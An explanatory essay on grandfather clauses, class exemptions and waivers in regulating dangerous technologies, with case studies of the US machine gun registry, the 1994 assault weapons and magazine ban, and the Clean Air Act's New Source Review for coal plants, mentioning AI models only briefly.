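# Grandfather clauses and waiver boards in the regulation of dangerous technologies, and their use for existing AI models

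## What grandfather clauses and waivers are, and how they can weaken a restriction

A grandfather clause keeps existing items or activities under the old rule while new ones fall under the new rule. A waiver is permission, granted on request, to do something that a rule otherwise forbids. Laws that restrict a dangerous technology usually contain one or the other, and many contain both, because the technology is normally in use by the time a legislature acts. People already own guns, firms run plants, and laboratories hold pathogens. The same problem arises for artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers released before a law on such models took effect. How much danger a restriction removes therefore depends on both the rule and its exemptions.

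Exemptions are common in ordinary law. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021), in *Unrules*, searched US federal statutes and regulations by computer and found roughly one word that lifts a duty for every five or six that impose one. They distinguish "carveouts", which lawmakers write into the rule, from "dispensations", which an agency later grants to a particular applicant. Grandfather clauses and class exemptions are both carveouts.

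### Three kinds of exemption

US regulation of lawnmower emissions is an everyday example of a grandfather clause. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission standards for new mowers but gives it almost no power over those already sold. The legal scholar Bruce Huber points out in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011) that a buyer can therefore run a mower for as long as it lasts, however much cleaner later models become.

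A grandfather clause needs a cut-off date, by which an item must have been on the market, on a register or in use to count as existing. Some clauses run indefinitely. Others have a sunset date, on which the exemption ends unless someone renews it, or a modification trigger, which ends the exemption when the owner changes the item beyond a stated amount. Berkeley, California, for example, requires energy and water improvements in an existing home only when the owner sells it or starts renovations worth $50,000 or more. As Huber observes, a trigger leaves the timing partly to the owner, who can put off the change forever, and it invites disputes over what counts as a change. A fixed date leads to fewer disputes, though firms will lobby for a late one.

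A class exemption covers a whole category of people or things, whether existing or new. Kansas once made it a crime to run a debt-adjusting business (managing debtors' repayments for them) but exempted lawyers, an exception the U.S. Supreme Court cited with approval in *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976). The exemption covered lawyers who qualified after the ban as well as those who already had, so the exempt group could grow, unlike a grandfathered group with a firm cut-off date, which can only stay the same size or shrink.

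Waivers are decided case by case. For example, a homeowner who wants to build a garage closer to the boundary than the zoning code permits applies to a local board, which makes a decision about that particular plot. A waiver board is any committee or agency unit that decides or advises on such requests. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reserves the word "waiver" for cases in which Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone from a requirement, though its *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) acknowledges that agencies use the word in various senses.

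The name "grandfather clause" comes from voting laws of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Several Southern US states imposed literacy tests and other barriers to voting but exempted men whose ancestors could vote before or just after the Civil War, so the barriers fell mainly on Black citizens. Oklahoma's 1910 version set the date at January 1, 1866. According to Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, only 57 of the state's 55,684 Black residents could meet that condition. The Supreme Court struck down the clause in *Guinn v. United States* (1915).

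### Why lawmakers exempt

Much of the case for exemptions rests on fairness. Someone who built a factory to the standard of the day relied on that standard, so it seems unfair to change it afterwards. Hsu (2006) recounts that this was part of Congress's reason for exempting existing power plants from new pollution controls in 1977. Huber finds the argument hard to limit. In its pure form it would forbid all legal change, and nobody can say where reliance begins. If the firm that built a factory deserves protection, perhaps a firm that had drawn up plans for one does too. Protecting reliance also favours owners who did the legal minimum over those who expected stricter rules and built to meet them.

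American courts allow legislatures to exempt existing businesses from a new restriction to protect those that relied on the old rules. In 1972 New Orleans banned pushcart food sellers from its French Quarter but exempted anyone who had worked there continuously for at least eight years before January 1 of that year. Two vendors qualified, one selling hot dogs and the other ice cream, each with 20 years or more in the Quarter. A rival with only two years there sued, claiming that the ban denied her equal protection of the laws. A federal appeals court agreed. It saw no reason to think that long-serving vendors were more likely to respect the Quarter's traditions, and it objected to a protected monopoly. In *Dukes* the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the city could reasonably suppose that newer businesses had less at stake and that a legislature may tackle a problem one step at a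 time. The decision allows such grandfather clauses but does not require them. The court applied a lenient test under which the distinction needs only a rational link to a legitimate aim. That test covers economic rules that neither touch fundamental rights nor sort people by traits such as race or religion.

Other constitutional provisions sometimes push lawmakers towards an exemption. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and an owner whose factory becomes worthless under a new rule can argue that the rule is a taking. The legal encyclopedia entry *Grandfather Clause* lists avoiding such challenges among the purposes of these clauses. But owners won only 9.8% of the regulatory-takings claims in a sample that Huber cites. US law also allows some retroactive burdens. The Superfund statute of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste that many of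 them had dumped lawfully, and the courts have mostly upheld it.

Refitting costs give a firmer reason, and the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, sets it out in a simple model. Let *h* be the harm if an accident happens, *x* the money spent on a safety device, and *p(x)* the probability of an accident with that device in place. A newcomer should choose the spending that makes *x + p(x)h* as small as possible; call it *x\**. An owner who already has an older device, bought for *x₁*, faces a different sum. The old money is gone, so keeping the device costs society only the expected harm that remains, while replacing it costs the new device plus whatever harm the new device fails to prevent. Exempting the owner is the better course when

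*p(x₁)h < x\* + p(x\*)h*.

Suppose the harm is $1 million, the old device leaves a 3% risk, and a new one costs $25,000 and leaves a 1% risk. Keeping the old device costs $30,000 in expected harm, while replacing it costs $35,000 including the remaining expected harm. The owner should therefore keep it, even though a newcomer with no protection should buy the new one. If the harm turns out to be $2 million, keeping the old device costs $60,000 and replacing it costs $45,000, so the exemption is no longer justified. On this reasoning, the more dangerous a technology proves to be, the weaker the argument for exempting its owners because of the cost of refitting.

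Shavell notes that the argument applies only to durable investments, not to conduct that people can change as they go, such as how often they inspect a tank for leaks. He adds that it weakens over time because old equipment costs more to maintain each year, so he doubts that an indefinite exemption makes sense for power plants. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness also cannot justify exemptions that lack significant limits.

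Some restricted uses have no ready substitute, and stopping them may do more harm than letting them continue. A class exemption or a waiver suits these essential uses better than a grandfather clause, because the need depends on what the item is used for and has little to do with its age. ACUS also counts emergencies among the reasons agencies need waiver powers, since an unforeseen event can make compliance impossible. It suggests that agencies also consider waivers for applicants who can show they will achieve the rule's purpose by other means.

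Finally, exemptions win votes. Richard Revesz, then director of a regulatory policy institute at New York University, described the exemption of existing polluters as a way to gain their support "or at least to blunt the opposition", in remarks reported by Harvey (2016). A stronger version of the argument is that there would be no restriction at all without the exemption. Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *Grandfathering*, studied arrangements ranging from long-lived common-property regimes to climate negotiations and concluded that exempting existing users can be the only way to bring the parties to the table. If that is so, the law should be compared with the status quo, in which the old items stay and new ones keep arriving, rather than with a stricter law that covers everything. A law that exempts every existing item but stops additions improves on the status quo, and a later legislature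 can still tighten it. By Huber's account, environmental groups have often reasoned this way and accepted relief for existing firms in order to make any progress.

The claim that a restriction could not pass without exemptions is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill without them. An industry has an incentive to say it will block a bill unless it gets an exemption, even if it lacks the votes. Congress evidently can burden existing firms when public demand is strong enough. Superfund imposed retroactive liability, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 immediately raised liability limits for the whole industry, although it gave existing single-hull tankers a phase-out schedule. The argument also assumes that a restriction with exemptions is better than no restriction, which its critics dispute.

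### The case against exempting

Economists have explained how exempting existing equipment can leave people worse off than having no law. When strict standards raise the price of new plants but don't apply to old ones, owners have a reason to keep the old plants running. Replacement slows, and the dirtiest equipment stays in service longest. *Regulating By Vintage* (Stavins, 2005) argues that total emissions can end up higher than without regulation. American coal-fired power plants are the standard example, although the studies that Huber cites disagree on whether emissions rose or fell. This effect occurs only if owners can prolong the life of old items and new items are safer than old ones. Where each generation of a technology is more dangerous than the last, slower replacement may be beneficial.

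Exemptions also give the firms that hold them a competitive advantage over newcomers, which must pay to comply, and those firms will want to keep it. Lawmakers may come to see exemptions as customary and hesitate to change rules without them. In 1998 two US senators introduced bills to hold the exempt power plants to the standards for new ones, but Congress enacted neither (Varadarajan 2003, *Billboards and Big Utilities*).

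An exemption can change behavior before the law takes effect. Damon and colleagues find that users who expect an exemption lose their reason to cut back early. Costello and Grainger study, in theory, markets in pollution or extraction rights, where governments usually hand out the first rights in proportion to past output. They find that firms that see this coming overproduce to qualify for more rights, which can leave the environment much worse off than having no regulation. Nash (2009) discusses the remedy of basing the exemption on activity that predates the restriction. The New Orleans council did this when it amended its ordinance in August 1972. It counted years of trade only up to the previous January, so no vendor could rush in to qualify.

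Waivers raise a separate objection because an official decides who gets one. In *Government by Waiver*, published in National Affairs, the legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that firms that depend on an agency's goodwill will not resist when the agency abuses its power. Coglianese and colleagues are less hostile to waivers, but they show that US law places fewer procedural checks on agencies when they lift obligations than when they impose them. ACUS recommends that agencies treat similar applicants alike, announce how long each waiver lasts and publish their reasons. It also says that an agency that grants many similar waivers should consider revising the rule.

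### Measuring erosion

A legislature that lets owners keep what they have until it wears out has accepted some danger for a limited time, and the restriction may still work as planned. The share of the restricted activity that goes on under exemptions is called the continued share. Erosion is a lasting rise in this share, or in the danger it carries, beyond what the restriction was meant to allow. To detect erosion, it helps to measure the size of the exempt stock over time, the continued share, and whether the conditions attached to exemptions lower the danger.

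A count of the exempt items shows whether an exemption is running out. Mowers built to an old standard, for example, break down over time, so their number falls without further action. But the count does not measure how heavily the items are used. Ten old plants that run day and night can pollute more than fifteen that run half the time. The count also does not reveal rebuilding, because an owner can replace a machine part by part without changing the total. And without a register or some other record, nobody can be sure that no new items have been added to a supposedly closed stock.

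The continued share measures how much use continues, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If a ban cuts the use of a chemical from 1,000 tonnes a year to 100, all of it under exemptions, the continued share is 10% of the old level and 100% of what remains. Both figures are correct, but they give opposite impressions of the ban. An approval rate, the share of decided requests that a board grants in whole or in part, is no substitute because it omits the quantities involved and the requests that nobody made. The continued share also treats every unit as equally harmful, so it can stay steady while an exempted use does serious damage. In 1973 the EPA exempted certain discharges from ships because, as one of its officials later explained, the agency did not think the matter important. For decades afterwards, ships released ballast water into the Great Lakes under that exemption and brought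 in zebra mussels, which clog drainage pipes and cause millions of dollars in damage a year.

Conditions can reduce the danger of what is allowed to continue, if people meet them. US rules gave owners of underground storage tanks already in use by May 1986 until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close them, with fines of up to $11,000 a day for tanks that kept operating without the upgrade. But in 2001 government auditors estimated that more than a quarter of all tanks did not comply with the regulations. Total risk can also rise even when everyone meets a condition. If the condition halves the risk of each item while the number of items triples, the total risk rises by half.

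Medical devices show how hard it can be to interpret the evidence on conditions for exemptions. A US manufacturer may skip the full safety review if its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already approved. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2011 report which found that only 1% of devices enter the market through the full review. They add that 70% of recalls of high-risk devices from 2005 to 2009 involved products from the shorter route. But if most high-risk devices took that route, most recalls would involve it even if its devices were no more dangerous than the rest. Judging the condition would require the recall rate per device on each route.

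## Exempting a fixed stock: machine guns, assault weapons and magazines

A grandfather clause is easiest to judge when nobody can add to the exempt stock after the cut-off date. The stock then shrinks as fast as owners break items, lose them, hand them in or send them abroad. If a constant fraction λ disappears each year, the stock after *t* years is

*S(t) = S₀e^(−λt)*,

where *S₀* is the stock on the cut-off date. The stock halves every ln 2 ÷ λ years, or about 0.69 ÷ λ. At a loss of 2% a year that takes about 35 years, and at 10% about 7.

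Makers who see a ban coming can raise *S₀* by producing more before the cut-off date. If they add 20% to the stock, it takes about nine years to fall back to its original size at a 2% annual loss rate, and less than two years at 10%. New items may also keep arriving after the cut-off. If *I* items arrive each year, the stock moves towards *I* ÷ λ instead of zero, and this level can be higher than the starting stock. The simple formula therefore works best for objects that are hard to make and hard to bring in, and poorly for anything that people can easily copy, such as the weights of an AI model.

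In 1986 the US Congress barred additions to the stock of registered machine guns. In 1994 it tried to do the same for assault weapons and magazines, a far larger stock that nobody had registered.

### Machine guns

A machine gun fires for as long as the shooter holds the trigger, whereas a semiautomatic fires one shot per pull. The federal government began regulating machine guns with the National Firearms Act of 1934, which set up a central registry and imposed a $200 tax each time someone made or transferred a gun. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2007), in *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record*, Congress was aiming at weapons that criminals had often used during Prohibition. Frank Iannamico, a writer for the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, recalls Sten submachine guns that sold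 for $125, less than the tax on the sale.

The 1934 act required anyone holding an unregistered gun to register it, and state authorities could then use the information to prosecute that person. In the *Haynes* case of 1968 the Supreme Court held that this violated the privilege against self-incrimination. According to ATF, the bureau that keeps the registry, the ruling made the act virtually unenforceable. Congress amended the act the same year and declared a 30-day amnesty, ending on December 1, 1968, during which people could register their weapons without consequence. After that, possessors could no longer register a gun, and any weapon not registered by then was contraband. But manufacturers and importers could still register new machine guns, so the legal civilian stock could keep growing for another 17 years.

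Since May 19, 1986, the Firearm Owners' Protection Act has barred civilians from possessing or trading machine guns, except those that someone lawfully possessed before that date. The other exception that ATF describes is for government agencies. ATF must approve every sale, gift or bequest of an exempt gun in advance. The registry lists each gun's make, model and serial number, its transfer history, and the name and address of the person entitled to it. Possessing an unregistered machine gun, or one registered to someone else, can bring ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

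The number of these transferable guns still in existence is uncertain. ATF's *Data & Statistics* page, updated in May 2026, gives about 234,718 for June 2025. Two earlier ATF counts, both reported in *Small Arms Review*, are lower. John Brown gives 182,619, apparently for the end of 2006, and Jeff Folloder gives 175,977 for February 2016. A closed stock should not grow by a third between 2016 and 2025, so the three counts probably do not measure the same thing and cannot be used to calculate a decay rate.

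ATF warns that the registry was never designed to produce such totals. Its figure may include guns that no longer work and guns now held by government bodies or by people abroad. Eric Larson, a critic who testified to Congress about the registry's errors, cites a 1981 internal report that found many guns still listed under owners who would have been 112 years old. Guns also leave the stock. *Small Arms Review* describes a widow who asked ATF to collect and destroy her husband's nearly 100 transferable machine guns.

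Prices suggest that demand far exceeds supply. Iannamico reports that manufacturers who knew of the 1986 deadline worked overtime to build and register guns before it, but prices still doubled overnight. Another Iannamico article describes a dealer's 1986 catalogue that offered Colt Thompson submachine guns from $3,500. They now sell for five or six figures. These are collectors' prices, not a systematic series, and general inflation accounts for some of the rise. The same dealer had charted steep increases between 1965 and 1979, so closing the registry cannot explain all of it.

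Legally owned machine guns seem to be very rare in crime, though the evidence is thin. GunCite, a website on gun control that draws on the criminologist Gary Kleck and the Bureau of Justice Statistics, counts at least two homicides with legally owned automatic weapons since 1934. Even if the true number is several times higher, it is tiny for a stock of this size. The closing of the registry probably explains little of this, because civilians could still acquire newly made machine guns for 52 of those years. Registration, the tax and advance approval were in place for much longer and are the likelier explanation.

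The exempt stock never included illegally converted machine guns, so destroying every transferable gun would not remove them. An Associated Press caption in the *Dumas Clarion* describes small pieces of plastic or metal that turn legal guns into home-made machine guns and are "helping to fuel gun violence".

### The 1994 ban and its exempt stock

The Violent Crime Control and Law Enforcement Act, in force from September 13, 1994, banned certain semiautomatic firearms, which it called assault weapons, for ten years. It named 18 models and added a features test. A rifle with a detachable magazine, for example, was banned if it had two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. The act also banned most magazines holding more than ten rounds. Weapons and magazines made before the act took effect stayed legal to own and sell. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An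 Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, put the exempt stock at more than 1.5 million assault weapons. They also cite gun industry sources who estimated that there were at least 25 million exempt magazines.

Owners did not have to register any of these. A draft bill would have required registration when an exempt gun changed hands, but legislators dropped that requirement while trying to broaden support. They also dropped a ban on "substantial substitutes" for the named weapons, which left only exact copies covered. Licensed dealers had to record gun sales but not magazine sales, and federal law required no records from private sellers.

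The debate in Congress gave manufacturers time to make more guns before the ban. Dealers and collectors expected the guns to become collectors' items, and their buying pushed prices up by 50% or more during 1994. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice as many assault weapons that year as their 1989 to 1993 average of roughly 100,000 a year. This added roughly 100,000 extra guns, although the 1994 figures may include some legal versions made after the cut-off date. If 2% of a stock of 1.5 million guns were lost each year, it would take three or four years to offset the increase.

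The surge was large enough to meet speculators' demand. Assault pistol prices returned to their earlier levels within about a year of the ban, and assault rifle prices did so by 1996. Machine-gun prices never fell back in this way.

The supply of magazines was even harder to limit, because the exemption covered those made abroad before the cut-off date. Importers had only to certify that the magazines were old enough, and officials had little means of checking. From 1995 to 2000 importers brought in about 4.7 million, nearly 3.7 million of them in 1999. The average was 790,000 a year, or 3.2% of the 25 million already in the country. Unless Americans lost or wore out more than that share each year, the exempt stock grew during the ban. Officials had approved the import of 47.2 million by the end of 2000, though importers may have requested more than they had as a margin.

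Magazine prices are mixed evidence of scarcity. Koper and colleagues collected advertisements from a national trade paper and estimated yearly price changes, adjusting for inflation, magazine size and the type of gun. Large handgun magazines cost nearly 80% more in 1998 than in 1993. Rifle magazine prices rose by over 40% in 1994 but were back to roughly pre-ban levels by 1998, perhaps because military surplus magazines fitted many civilian rifles. Even a sharp rise may not have put off many buyers, since before the ban a magazine for the TEC-9 assault pistol cost about $16.50 and the pistol itself about $260.

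Exempt magazines also made new guns more dangerous. Intratec, the maker of the TEC-9, replaced it with a legal model called the AB-10, for "after ban". It had no threaded barrel or barrel shroud, but it accepted the old 32-round magazines. New AR-15-type rifles also took magazines made for the banned versions. A buyer could therefore put an exempt magazine in a new gun and get the ammunition capacity that the law was meant to limit.

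### What the evaluations found

Congress ordered a study of the ban's effects, due within 30 months. The criminologists Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper delivered it in 1997, and Koper's 2004 report extended the analysis to 2003. Koper and colleagues reasoned that the ban could reduce deaths and injuries only if the weapons became harder to get and offenders then used them less. So they looked first at prices and production, then at guns recovered by police, and then at the harm from shootings. Because gun crime was falling throughout the 1990s, they tracked assault weapons as a share of recovered guns rather than by raw count.

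The share fell in all six cities they examined. The table shows five of them, and its last column also counts the modified, legal versions of the banned guns as assault weapons.

| City and type of police data | Share before the ban | Share after the ban | Change | Change with legal substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, all recovered guns | 2.53% (1990–93) | 1.71% (1995–2000) | −32% | −30% |
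| St. Louis, all recovered guns | 1.33% (1992–93) | 0.91% (1995–2003) | −32% | −24% |
| Boston, all traced guns | 2.16% (1991–93) | 0.60% (2000–02) | −72% | −60% |
| Milwaukee, murder cases | 5.91% (1991–93) | 4.91% (1995–98) | −17% | +2% |
| Anchorage, guns tested as evidence | 3.57% (1987–93) | 2.13% (1995–2000) | −40% | no figure |

The later Boston figure is based on only 11 guns, Milwaukee's on 13 and Anchorage's on 8, and the changes in Milwaukee and Anchorage were not statistically significant. Most of the decline came from pistols, but in Miami the share of assault rifles rose from 0.27% to 0.37%. Koper and colleagues suggest that rifle owners were content with the legal substitutes, whose production exceeded the 1994 level by 1999, while buyers of assault pistols were not.

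Guns with large magazines, which made up 14% to 26% of guns used in crime before the ban, showed no such decline. In Baltimore, they made up 14% of guns linked to violent crime in 1993 and about 14% in 2002 and 2003. In Milwaukee, their share of guns recovered in murder investigations rose from 21% before the ban to over 36% in 1997 and 1998. In Anchorage, the figures for handguns fell, rebounded and fell again. Koper and colleagues attribute the lack of a decline to the size of the exempt stock and the imports that replenished it.

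Koper and colleagues do not credit the ban for the drop of about 38% in gun homicides between 1994 and 1999. If the ban had worked as intended, the remaining shootings should have become less deadly, but the share of violent gun crimes that ended in death barely changed, from 2.9% in 1992 and 1993 to 2.94% in 2001 and 2002.

The 1997 evaluation was more positive, estimating that gun murders in 1995 were about 7% below the expected level. That estimate assumed that offenders were using fewer large magazines as well as fewer assault weapons, which later data undermined. Other early findings were also mixed. One study found fewer assault weapons among guns recovered in Baltimore in the first half of 1995, while another found no decline in Milwaukee homicides through 1996.

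The 2004 findings show that the exemption kept large magazines in criminal use. They leave open whether fewer large magazines would save lives, because use never fell enough to test the idea. Any benefit would probably have been modest. In a study of handgun attacks in Jersey City, about 3% of gunfire incidents involved more than ten shots, and these produced nearly 5% of the gunshot victims. Koper and colleagues treat 5% as a reasonable upper limit on the reduction in victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* summarises opponents' objections that the features listed in the ban were largely cosmetic and that few violent crimes involved the guns. Both objections have force against the ban on weapons, but much less against the limit on magazines.

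The ban expired on September 13, 2004, so the effect of a longer ban is unknown. Ten years was a short trial for goods that last this long. Even with no imports, an annual loss of 2% would have removed only 18% of the exempt magazines by then, and an annual loss of 10% would have removed 63%.

### Why the two exemptions turned out differently

Registration let officials tell exempt machine guns from illegal ones. A machine gun missing from the registry is illegal in civilian hands, however old it is. By contrast, only magazines made after the ban had to carry serial numbers, so an unmarked magazine looked exempt.

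Control over transfers mattered at least as much. The buyer of an exempt machine gun needs federal approval, and the registry then records who holds the gun. An owner of an exempt assault weapon could sell it privately without a federal record. Koper and Roth warned in their first evaluation that cheap surplus guns would pass from dealers and speculators into this private market, where people barred from owning guns could get them more easily.

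The exempt stock of machine guns was also smaller relative to demand than the stock of magazines. ATF's latest figure for transferable machine guns is less than 1% of the estimated number of exempt magazines in 1995. High prices now deter most would-be buyers of machine guns, but a criminal who could afford a pistol could generally afford a magazine for it.

Durability determines how long an exemption matters, but it does not explain the difference, since well-kept guns of every kind can last for decades. It prolongs what appears to be a small risk from machine guns, whereas it prolonged a supply of magazines that offenders were still using. Waiting for those magazines to wear out was a poor substitute for controlling who could buy them.

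Manufacturers rushed to beat both the 1986 and 1994 deadlines, but in 1986 they had to register each machine gun by the cut-off date, which capped the civilian stock from that day. In 1994 they had months to build more while the law was debated, and importers could keep adding old foreign magazines for years afterwards. An earlier cut-off date, like the one New Orleans chose for its pushcart vendors, would have removed the incentive to stockpile, but it would have required a record of what existed on that date. The registry could have provided that record for machine guns, but there was no registry for magazines.

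## Exempting plants and products that can be renewed

The formula for a closed stock assumes that a steady fraction of the exempt items disappears each year, but repair can push that fraction close to zero. The owner of a power plant can replace boiler tubes and turbine blades until little of the original remains, and the law may still treat it as an existing plant. For chemicals and medical devices, the law exempts a recipe or a design, so the exempt stock can legally grow. A new factory can make an old chemical, and a manufacturer can use an old device as the template for a new one.

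### How a rule for new plants keeps old ones running

Suppose an old plant costs 60 a year to run. A new one would cost 55 a year, including a yearly share of its construction cost, so the owner plans to replace the old plant. The legislature then requires pollution controls on new plants only, which add 10 a year. The new plant would now cost 65, so the owner keeps the old one. If the old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, a new plant without controls 6, and a new plant with controls 2, then because of the rule, emissions stay at 10 instead of falling to 6.

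| Rule | Owner's cheapest choice | Yearly cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | New plant without controls | 55 | 6 |
| Controls on new plants only | Old plant | 60 | 10 |
| Controls on all plants | New plant with controls | 65 | 2 |

The last row assumes that adding controls to the old plant would cost 15 a year, more than building them into a new one.

The rise in emissions lasts until the old plant's running cost passes 65. If that cost climbs by 1 a year, the owner switches after about five years, and another five years of cleaner operation make up for the extra pollution. But if the owner can hold the cost at 62 by steadily replacing worn parts, the owner never switches. If the controls added only 3 a year, the new plant's cost would be 58, and the owner would still replace the old plant.

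Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, expects the most harm where equipment lasts a long time, newer models are much cleaner and older ones get dirtier with age. Cars wear out faster than power plants, and the rise in some of their emissions was brief. Stavins reports an estimate that the 1981 US emission standards for new cars cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years, as drivers kept older cars longer. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower than expected without the standards.

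Safety regulation can have a similar bias. In Regulation's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983), Peter Huber (not Bruce Huber) distinguished the "old" risks of familiar activities, such as driving and coal mining, from the "new" risks of technologies such as nuclear power. Regulators try to reduce old risks and keep new ones out, and he argued that this often worsens the hazards regulation is meant to reduce. The difference lies partly in the burden of proof. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?*, US regulators had to prove a "significant risk" before restricting workers' exposure to benzene, whereas a company with a new bioengineered pesticide had to satisfy the regulator before selling it. The objection is strong when the new product would replace something worse, but weaker when it would add to existing dangers, since slowing its arrival is then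 the purpose of the rule.

### New Source Review and "routine maintenance"

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited sulfur dioxide from new coal boilers, and Congress tightened the rules in 1977 with a permit programme called New Source Review. Large new utility boilers had to remove up to 90% of the gas, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. The requirement did not apply to boilers whose construction had started before September 18, 1978.

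Lawmakers assumed these boilers would run for about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Yet more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

Under the law's modification trigger, an existing plant lost its exemption if the owner made a major change that increased its emissions. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not count, but nobody had drawn a clear line between routine work and a major change. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, trace the resulting dispute. In 1988 EPA decided that Wisconsin Electric's planned overhaul of several coal units went beyond routine work, and a court agreed in 1990. In 1992 EPA adopted a rule that let owners make efficiency improvements even if emissions rose as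 a result.

Enforcement was light until November 1999, when the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. It wanted the plants to install scrubbers or close immediately, and it sought penalties of up to $27,500 for each day of violation. The utilities replied that they had only replaced worn parts with similar ones, and that EPA had changed its definition of routine work. EPA denied this and said the projects had added capacity and lengthened the plants' lives.

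Each side had a good example. By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so far that they were often or always out of service. Bialek and colleagues recount that Duke rebuilt parts of them between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original price of the whole generating unit, which is hard to call maintenance. The other side could point to Detroit Edison, which in 2000 wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have used less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this would trigger New Source Review. To avoid the requirement, the company agreed not to run the plant harder than before.

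Whether a renovation ends a plant's exemption also depends on how regulators measure emissions. Rebuilding a worn-out boiler may leave its hourly emissions unchanged but allow it to run many more hours, so its yearly emissions rise. Duke Energy argued that only an increase in the hourly rate should count. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not require EPA to use that test. Rabinowitsh remarks in *Bringing New Source Review Back* that the long dispute over older plants had made the Court the final arbiter of clean air policy, a role it is not supposed to have.

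Under a rule EPA issued in August 2003, replacement work would count as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. At that rate an owner could have rebuilt an entire plant in five years without losing the exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram conclude that the rule effectively removed the risk of having to add controls, though a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2006. Nash and Revesz accept that the Bush administration's policy would have encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it would have discouraged other useful modernisation by letting owners patch up old plants instead. In April 2003, before the rule was issued, the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended ending the exemption for older plants, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group.

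A trigger is therefore difficult to set, because a loose one lets owners renew a plant indefinitely and a strict one discourages repairs that would save fuel. Bushnell and Wolfram compared exempt plants without scrubbers, which had much to lose from the lawsuits, with plants that already had them. The plants at risk cut capital spending more, but their fuel efficiency did not measurably fall. The threat of lawsuits also had some benefit. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, found that shortly before the 1999 lawsuits, emissions fell at the plants that EPA was most likely to sue.

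### How much longer the exempt plants lasted

Exempt boilers ran less and retired more often than newer ones, as one would expect of older equipment, so a simple comparison of the two groups gives the wrong answer about the exemption's effect. To separate that effect from the effect of age, Bialek and colleagues assembled records on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, during which 542 boilers retired. They adjusted for each boiler's age, size and owner, the price of gas relative to coal, and state and federal limits on sulfur dioxide. They also classified boilers by their original status so that later upgrades could not distort the comparison.

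The published version of that study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates held steady, half of a group of boilers would retire within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. The study estimates the resulting damage from sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 draft estimated $65 billion for 1998 alone, so the dollar figure depends heavily on the method, but both versions found that the exemption delayed retirement.

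Bialek and colleagues report that *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, which covered coal units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012, also found that units retired later where the rules for old and new plants differed more. An earlier American study, described by Stavins, found that regulation raised the average age of generating plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983.

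The evidence that total pollution rose is much weaker. The same American study mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions. Stavins suggests this may be because coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a new plant was not necessarily cleaner than an old one. Bushnell and Wolfram found that plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to close than others, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But these plants were much less likely to close if the surrounding areas were strict too, perhaps because their owners had nowhere cheaper nearby to build a replacement.

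*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) helps explain how a rule can delay replacement without raising emissions. Heutel modeled boiler owners who choose each year whether to scrap a boiler, add a scrubber or switch to cleaner coal. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of them were exempt from the 1970 standards. In the model, weaker standards for new boilers would have led to more investment, as the theory predicts, but also to more pollution, because much of the new equipment would have burned coal instead of oil or gas. Ending the exemption in 1985 would have cut emissions in 1995 by 60%. That figure comes from a simulation that treats the standards as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel.

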